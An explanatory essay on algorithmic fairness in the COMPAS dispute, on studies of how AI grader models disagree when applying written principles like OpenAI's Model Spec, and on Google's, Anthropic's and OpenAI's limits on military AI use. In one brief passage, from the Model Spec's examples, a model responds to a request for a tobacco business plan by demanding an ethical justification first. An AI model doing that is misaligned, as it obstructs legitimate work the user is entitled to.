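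In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with Northpointe on the statistics, though they said they were not promoting COMPAS or endorsing the use of risk scores at sentencing. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 of the cases. Among defendants with low scores, police rearrested 35% of those who were Black and 29% of those who were white. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high scores. The scores also ranked people about equally well within each race. In a random pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender of the same race, the reoffender had the higher score about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. The paper used the definition of bias in the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased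 if the same score predicts different results for different groups. The researchers also worried that a false alarm about bias would stop states from using risk scores to send fewer people to prison.

Flores and colleagues also objected to the method, noting that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, though this criticism applies as much to Broward County as to the reporters. They also objected to merging medium and high scores. When they counted only high scores as a warning, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This doesn't clear COMPAS of the charge, because although the gap was smaller in percentage points, a Black non-reoffender was almost three times as likely as a white one to get the label, instead of about twice as likely.

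A later correction affects the table more. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters' data-processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in the two-year file. The base rates and positive predictive values above are therefore too high. The two error rates should change little, because one is calculated only from people who reoffended and the other only from people who did not.

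### Why both sides could be right about the numbers

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the four measures constrain one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds in any group, where *p* is the base rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting flags in a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* reoffend. The score misses a fraction FNR of these reoffenders and correctly flags the other *pN*(1 − FNR). Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

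Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. In both groups, the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 ≈ 17% |

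The score's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, yet a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score correctly flags more people there. Because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, group A also has more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

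A court could remove the difference in false positive rates by ignoring four in every seven of A's flags, chosen at random. A's false positive rate would fall to 17% and its PPV would stay at 0.6, but its false negative rate would rise from 40% to about 74%, so about 371 of its 500 reoffenders would be treated as low risk. Another remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with the same two base rates, in which a lower cut-off for B brings both false positive rates to 26.9%. This equalises the rates by wrongly flagging more people in B, without helping anyone in A. It also means that two people with the same estimated risk can get different labels because of their group.

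The identity explains why Broward County had to have some gap, but not its full size. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the difference in base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones received the label. A different cut-off or a better formula could have changed that part of the gap.

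### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that state a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The result concerns three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that in each group 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two, called balance conditions, require that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that reoffenders do too. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

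To see why, let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of reoffenders, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to 1 − *y* = *x*(1 − *p*) / *p*. The left side is the same for both groups, so if their base rates differ, *x* must be 0 and *y* must be 1. Every non-reoffender then scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

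Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. Giving everybody the shared base rate as their score satisfies all three, but a judge then can't use the score to tell individuals apart. For yes-or-no labels, Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception. If everyone flagged reoffends, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if many reoffenders aren't flagged.

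Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come even close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Broward County was far from both. Their theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer, so abandoning COMPAS would not avoid the conflict.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends this work by treating unfairness as a matter of degree, since a small imbalance worries people less than a large one. It links calibration and the two balance conditions in one equation. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, people decide whether to comply with the law partly in response to the rule that classifies them, and a suitable rule can then satisfy equal error rates and equal PPV together. By Chouldechova's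 identity, this normally requires the rule to equalize the groups' base rates. That might work for tax audits, where people can learn the rule and adjust, but it is less plausible for defendants who don't know how the formula works.

### The dispute about values

None of these results establishes which definition of fairness matters. Kleinberg and colleagues say they have no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

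A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours calibration. A defendant who will not reoffend wants the same chance of avoiding a high-risk label as any other such defendant, which favours equal false positive rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both demands follow the maxim of treating like cases alike. The two sides disagree about whether "like" means having the same score or behaving the same way afterwards. Fairness therefore looks very much like one of Gallie's essentially contested concepts. Commercial interest can't fully explain the disagreement, since Flores and colleagues were not selling a product.

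The choice has practical consequences. Chouldechova analyses a simple sentencing policy that gives defendants with a high-risk label a longer penalty. If the label added a year, at the rates in the table Black non-reoffenders would serve on average about two and a half months more than white non-reoffenders. If courts instead used the label to offer people job training, the complaint would be different, because a false positive would be someone who got help without needing it.

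Arrest records add a problem that none of these measures can solve. The police can arrest people who committed no crime and miss people who did. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, repeats a warning from earlier researchers that if the police concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, police records will over-represent those groups and neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people in each group commit new crimes, but the police catch every offender in A and only three in five in B. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the worked example. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those arrests and still badly underestimate crime in B. Flores and colleagues accept that rearrest rates reflect the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but they don't count this as bias in the test.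 Anyone who thinks a fair score must predict crimes rather than arrests would disagree.

### Hedden's coins and the replies

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that people had given most of these measures too much moral weight. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups might be required for fairness. To rule out the others, Hedden needed one plainly fair method of prediction that violated them all.

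In his example, everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. Each person's score is the number on their label, and the prediction is heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as the labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the PPV is 75% in A and 60% in B. The rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to even and therefore harder to predict, not because anyone has wronged the people there.

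In the COMPAS dispute, the example counts against both the equal error rates that ProPublica wanted and the equal PPV that Northpointe offered in its defence. Only the calibration that Flores and colleagues tested is unaffected. Hedden adds that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, that calibration is probably not enough by itself, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. In such cases he would often leave the prediction alone and change the decision, for instance by setting different thresholds for denying bail, or change the social conditions behind the numbers.

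Several critics reply that defendants are not like coins. In *People are not coins*, a summary of a response she wrote with three colleagues, Hertweck (2023) argues that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a program like COMPAS judges a defendant by what other people with similar answers did. The Stanford entry reports a different objection from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, which concerns a history of injustice that rooms A and B lack. They argue that past injustice can be the reason a model works less well for a disadvantaged group, and that officials who accept such a model when they could reasonably improve it reinforce that injustice.

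Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the idea that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, because people belong to many groups at once and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In the Broward data, for example, high-risk scores meant similar things for Black and white defendants, but according to ProPublica, 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

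Calibration is also compatible with crude discrimination. Suppose a program gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. If those scores matched each group's actual rate, the program would be perfectly calibrated, yet a judge who detained everyone above 0.4 would lock up all of A and none of B. The statistician Sharad Goel argues in an abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)* that calibration is desirable but gives little guarantee of equitable decisions, and that insisting on equal error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

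Hedden's argument refutes the view that fairness always requires equal error rates, since a single counterexample defeats a universal rule. It cannot show that the gap in Broward County involved no unfairness. To show that, someone would have to examine how the county's defendants got their records and what the courts did with the scores.

### Choosing a definition

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose calling a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm because of traits such as race. This principle helps to organise the dispute but doesn't end it, because it leaves open which features justify detention. If actual reoffending justifies it, the principle points towards equal error rates. If estimated risk justifies it, people with the same estimate should have the same prospects, whatever the error rates.

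Other recent work looks at who chooses the measure of fairness. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked stakeholders to pick their own measures and say how large a gap they would tolerate. Some began by demanding perfect equality but relaxed this once they considered what was feasible, and participants' priorities shifted during the exercise. A company that surveys the public only once about fairness may therefore record opinions that would change with more thought. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which studies mathematical models of repeated group decisions, proposes giving everyone affected an equal voice in the choice. This could make a decision more legitimate, but a majority could still vote for a rule that burdens a minority.

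Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the debate asks too much of algorithms. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness belongs to the entire system of decision-making, including officials, appeals and the law. On this view, equal error rates would not settle whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. He still regards unequal error rates as a useful warning sign, but he wants democratic politics to decide how much inequality an institution must correct. He suggests that companies liked the narrower question of whether an algorithm is fair because they could answer it with technical adjustments.

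### What a promise of fair AI would have to specify

An auditor can test a company's promise of "fair" AI only if the company names the groups, the outcome, the measure, the cut-off and the largest gap it will accept, and says how it calculates the gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter, and it does in the figures from Flores and colleagues. Counting only high scores as a warning cut the difference in false positive rates from about 20 percentage points to 9 but raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.9, so a company could truthfully report either an improvement or a deterioration.

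Sometimes an outside authority has already supplied a definition. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. COMPAS would have failed such a test, since 41% of Black defendants in ProPublica's table had low scores, compared with 65% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63. Few people think the rule suits criminal risk, because even a perfect prediction would fail it if base rates differed enough. Its advantage is that an employer can't choose a more flattering test after seeing the results.

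Auditors also need to report more than one measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a single figure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It cites a study in which researchers adjusted hiring data until the usual measures showed parity, but a separate check still found a disparity of about 10%. Using more measures helps, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite set of criteria can certify a score as fair, because differences between the groups can remain where none of the criteria apply. An honest certificate would list which tests the company passed and which it failed.

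It should also cover whether the product works. Narayanan knows of no vendor of automated hiring tools that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance, though bias audits are standard in that industry. A program that rejected applicants at random would have equal error rates for every group, so it would pass an audit that measured only those rates. Broader promises, such as the Dumfries House principle that people should share AI's benefits fairly, are even harder to audit because they don't specify an outcome to measure.

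ProPublica calculated error rates for COMPAS without seeing its formula, using defendants' scores, race and later arrests from public records in Florida. Banks and private employers have no general duty to disclose such records, so an outsider who wants to check whether they keep their promises of fairness will usually need a contract or a law that gives access to the results.

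## Written rules for AI models: measuring how differently they are read

Researchers can measure how often readers apply the same written rule differently by giving several AI models the same rule and the same answer to grade, then counting how often their verdicts differ. AI companies have made this easier by writing down the principles their models should follow and using other models to grade answers against them. The COMPAS dispute did not provide such a measure, because it was about which definition of fairness to use.

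### What the documents contain

OpenAI has published a document called the Model Spec since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can override defaults, such as the usual tone of an answer, but not hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. In one of the Model Spec's worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the non-compliant one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

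Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude was a list of principles for choosing the better of two answers. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses it to generate training examples and rank answers, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

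*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, trains a model on written principles. The company prompts a model with harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the company trains a new model on the rewritten answers. A grader then compares pairs of the new model's answers, again using a random principle, and the company trains the model further on the grader's choices. If the principle is to minimise harm, the result depends on whether the grader counts hurt feelings as harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of a developer telling a model to be "just", which can also be read in different ways.

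### Requests that force a choice

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately set principles against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models turn each pair into a request that could be satisfied only by favouring one value. In one, a user about to face a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers then added versions in which the user leans towards one value and removed near-duplicates, which left more than 300,000 requests.

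Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered requests that each set two values against each other, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. But these figures measure behaviour, and the companies do not all train on the same document, so Claude and an OpenAI model might differ because they follow different rules.

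The researchers therefore also gave three graders the same document, the full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers.

Raw agreement flatters graders, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose every grader flags 40% of answers at random. Two of them will both flag 16% of the answers (0.4 × 0.4) and both pass 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they agree on 52% by luck alone. The three real graders flagged 40% on average, and the average pair agreed on 72%, so

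kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

The graders were thus a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on the rubric in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI. A similar statistic there was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between people and a model grader. Zhang and colleagues had designed their requests to be hard, which may explain some of the difference.

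Claude flagged more answers than o3, perhaps because it had a stricter standard, but that would not explain all of their disagreement. The published rates imply that Claude flagged an answer that o3 passed in about 23% of cases, and that o3 flagged an answer that Claude passed in about 10%, which would never happen if they differed only in strictness.

Individual cases suggest that the models disagree for different reasons. A parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. People could also disagree about whether honesty forbids misleading omissions. In another case, a model gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans. o3 flagged the answer for lacking a disclaimer about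 financial advice, while Claude passed it as educational. One more sentence in the Model Spec about when to add disclaimers would probably settle that disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles rather than oversight or error. They may be right, but even a verdict with a reasonable explanation might change if the grader were asked again.

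There is better evidence that some of the rules conflict. In a random sample of requests, a majority of the graders faulted all five OpenAI models 1.1% of the time. The figure was 5.1% for requests where those models' answers diverged strongly. When answers vary that much, at least one should normally comply, unless the rules make compliance nearly impossible. For example, when a user asks for risky information that might be for legitimate research, helping can break the safety rules, while refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions".

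### Rules applied to ordinary conversations

He and colleagues used real conversations with chatbots instead of invented dilemmas. They took 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution, reworded each as a requirement, and used five openly available models to judge whether a chatbot's answer complied. The models' verdicts were split in more than half the cases for 20 of the requirements, and in more than 85% of cases for two of them. One of these two required, among other things, that an answer "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other required that it "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

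These figures look worse than those for the Model Spec partly because of how the researchers counted. When one of five graders dissents, the case counts as a split, although six of the ten pairs of graders still agree.

The wording probably matters more. The original principles were written for choosing the better of two answers, such as the one that does more to recognise equality. The graders instead had to answer yes or no on whether a single answer clearly recognises equality, without the option of "does not apply". That question makes much less sense for a soup recipe. Two graders with identical views about equality could disagree, because one might pass the recipe for violating nobody's rights and the other might fail it for never mentioning them.

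To test remedies, He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the graders say yes, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With five graders, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97.

One remedy was to tell all the graders to use the same method of interpretation. The researchers adapted twelve methods from American law. One reads a rule's text narrowly, another reads it broadly in light of its purpose, and the other ten are more specific conventions. On the five rules that had divided the graders most, entropy was highest or nearly highest when no method was specified. Many of the methods reduced it for a rule about not making assumptions about users, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The choice of method also matters because narrow and broad readings often lead to opposite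 verdicts. A company that imposes one method gets more consistency by making a choice the rule left open.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. An AI model proposed new wordings for five rules, and a single grader applied each wording using all twelve methods in turn.

| Original rule (shortened) | New wording (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
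| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

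Most of the seven people who reviewed these changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the first three changes replace a duty to do something with a ban. The soup recipe now passes easily, but so does a history essay that describes slavery without opposing it, which might have failed under the old rule. In the last two rows the wording barely changes, and it's hard to see what dispute about values the change could have settled. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. A single model gave all the verdicts in the table, so the experiment also doesn't show whether different models would agree on how to apply the new wordings.

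### Separating noise from interpretation

A grader that contradicts itself will also disagree with other graders, whatever the rule means. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of disagreement in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by having models apply short written principles to pairs of chatbot answers and vote for the answer each principle favoured. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they voted the same way 72% of the time. A single model, run again on the same material, agreed with itself 81% of the time.

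Different models disagreed in 28% of cases, and repeated runs of one model disagreed in 19%. Clifford and colleagues stress this gap, which does suggest that models interpret some principles differently. But roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between models would have appeared even if the same model had been run again.

They also kept the principles fixed and changed how the votes were combined. A model that weighed the principles for itself reached the same result as a simple majority vote only 73% of the time. Clouser and Gert made much the same complaint about medical ethics, that a list of principles doesn't tell anyone what to do when the principles clash.

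*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the study of legal methods, tested six graders on 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec. Each grader saw a rule either alone or among all the others. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. When graders saw all the rules together, their verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the grader, and nearly always towards leniency. Different values can't explain these shifts, because the grader, the rule and the answer stayed the same.

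Liao and colleagues also compared each grader's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its judgments on the separate rules, where one broken rule counts as a violation of the set. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase may occur because more rules give a grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of compliant answers on each rule, and these errors were independent, it would flag 68% of fully compliant answers for at least one of the 57 rules.

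Changing either the grader or the rules reduced the conflicts. Training one grader to match its own separate verdicts cut them from 71% to 37.5%, though a more consistent grader is not necessarily more correct. Rewriting the rules without changing the grader resolved the conflict in about a fifth of cases and created a new one in 4%. Liao and colleagues conclude that both the graders and the drafting of the rules contribute to the conflicts.

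### Whether more detail helps

Making rules more detailed has had mixed results. Liao and colleagues reduced conflicts with rewritten rules that specified which rules took priority and when exceptions applied. Clifford and colleagues had a model revise principles using examples where the principles had failed, but agreement between models on how to vote rose only from 72% to 73%. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 83% to 81%, perhaps because the revised principles were more complex.

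More detailed instructions have also had mixed results when people label legal texts. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students sorted passages from US Supreme Court opinions by their style of interpretation. Their agreement rose after the researchers gave them a chart that broke the decision into simpler questions, though practice may also have helped. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), agreement on some categories stayed low despite more examples and decision rules, and the researchers suspected that the concepts themselves were the problem. Annotators agreed much more on whether a judge had relied on case law than on whether the judge had appealed to legal principles and values.

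Precedents are another option. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a procedure in which people or models consult earlier decisions before making a new one. The procedure aims to match a particular community's norms, so it may reduce disagreement by adopting that community's answer, which outsiders can still reject.

OpenAI has found that "real consensus is often possible" among its staff when they write down trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. The Warnock Committee's 14-day limit on embryo research is a similar case. But OpenAI's staff share an employer and have to release a product, so they have more reason to agree than the public does.

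### People instead of graders

Disagreement between graders is therefore weak evidence of a dispute about values. Agreement can mislead too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can settle on one reading of a contested term and hide the others. Five graders trained on similar text might all share a reading of "fair" that many people would reject. Human verdicts don't purely reflect values either. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined data that companies and researchers use to train models, and found that annotators often made arbitrary choices where the principles left them discretion.

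OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not have to read the Model Spec, each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests. OpenAI chose requests where people might reasonably differ about the best answer. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

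The 80% figure comes from comparing people's views with one model's reading of the document, and OpenAI accepts that a different model might have read it differently. Still, random error would be unlikely to cluster on subjects people already argue about. OpenAI also had participants rate individual criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Such ratings can distinguish people who want opposite things from people who want the same thing to different degrees.

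OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, which tightened loose wording where the existing principle already matched what people wanted. According to LLMBase, a website that summarises AI news, OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that someone ranking single answers would not see, such as mass political manipulation. The participants had no chance to check the final proposals, and OpenAI decided which of their preferences became rules.

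## Company limits on military use: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI could decide for itself which of the public's preferences to include in its Model Spec, but a company that wants to limit what an army does with its models needs the army to accept the limit, and the army may have other suppliers. Google published such limits in 2018 and withdrew them in 2025. Anthropic refused to give up two limits in 2026, and the US Defense Department excluded the company from its supply chain. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the department and said that the agreement protected the same two limits and a third.

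### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its staff objected when they learned of this in early 2018. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month, but Gizmodo, which first reported the resignations, put the number at about a dozen.

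Google confirmed at the start of June that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported. So the staff had stopped the work before any written rule forbade it, much as the outcry over Tuskegee came before the Belmont Report.

Google's principles began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. It then listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy.

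| What Google ruled out | Qualifying words | What the words left open |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Allowed if benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Whose benefits and risks count, and who weighs them |
| Weapons, and other technologies for injuring people | "principal purpose or implementation"; "directly facilitate injury" | General software that soldiers also use to find targets |
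| Technologies for surveillance | "violating internationally accepted norms" | Surveillance that many governments practise, or whose legality they dispute |
| Technologies that contravene international law and human rights | "purpose"; "widely accepted principles" | Products with a lawful purpose that a customer uses to violate rights |

The wording of this list could be read as either allowing or ruling out Project Maven. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort video and that a person still decided whether to fire. The protesters could have replied that an air force sorts such video largely to choose targets.

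The list clearly ruled out some work, such as building a missile's guidance system, but it did not rule out all work with the military. In the same announcement, Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said that in judging a risky use, it would consider whether it was selling a general-purpose tool or building something for one customer. A cloud computing contract would therefore be easier to justify than a custom project, even if an army used both for the same job.

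### Who applied the principles

Google's own employees applied its AI principles. In December 2018 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, described three levels of review: a "responsible innovation" team for daily work, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. He said that Google had done more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition product. In October 2018, Google had also withdrawn from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason it withdrew.

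Google announced an outside advisory council of eight people on 26 March 2019, with four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, but without it Google's executives were the sole judges of what the principles meant. The staff and the executives who picked the council evidently disagreed about whose values it should represent.

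Google executives seem to have read the company's 2018 AI principles more loosely over time. In December 2022, with the principles still in force, Google accepted a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, which was worth up to $9 billion in total and split with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A more innocent explanation is that having four suppliers made it easier for Google to take some jobs and leave others.

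Google removed the list, including the ban on weapons, in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that supports national security. The new principles kept the vaguest phrases from 2018, promising benefits that substantially outweigh the risks and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

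A company can honestly change its mind about defence work, and Google did so in public. But people who had relied on its 2018 list, including staff who joined because of it, had no effective way to object. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar ones with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its personnel.

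### What staff could enforce in 2018, and since

Employee pressure led Google to limit its military work in 2018, although no court, contract or written rule required it to. Later protests achieved much less. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that it and Amazon held with the Israeli government. In May nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and within a year it withdrew its list of AI applications it would not pursue.

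Maven was a small contract that Google could drop without losing much money, but government cloud computing had since become a large business. Google had also laid off thousands of people in 2023, so managers probably worried less about threats to resign. Few staff know much about classified projects, and they can't protest against what they don't know about. The protest against Maven had itself only partly succeeded, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

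AI employees still have some power, particularly researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief "in their personal capacities" supporting Anthropic against the government, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They asked a court to protect another company's right to refuse, which is much safer than refusing their own employer's work.

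### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Customers had to accept a usage policy that listed prohibited uses. The version for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was fairly permissive and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

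In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

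In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February and gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

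He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the department on making them reliable. Anthropic was therefore defending a much narrower limit than the one Google had promised in 2018.

### The penalties and two court rulings

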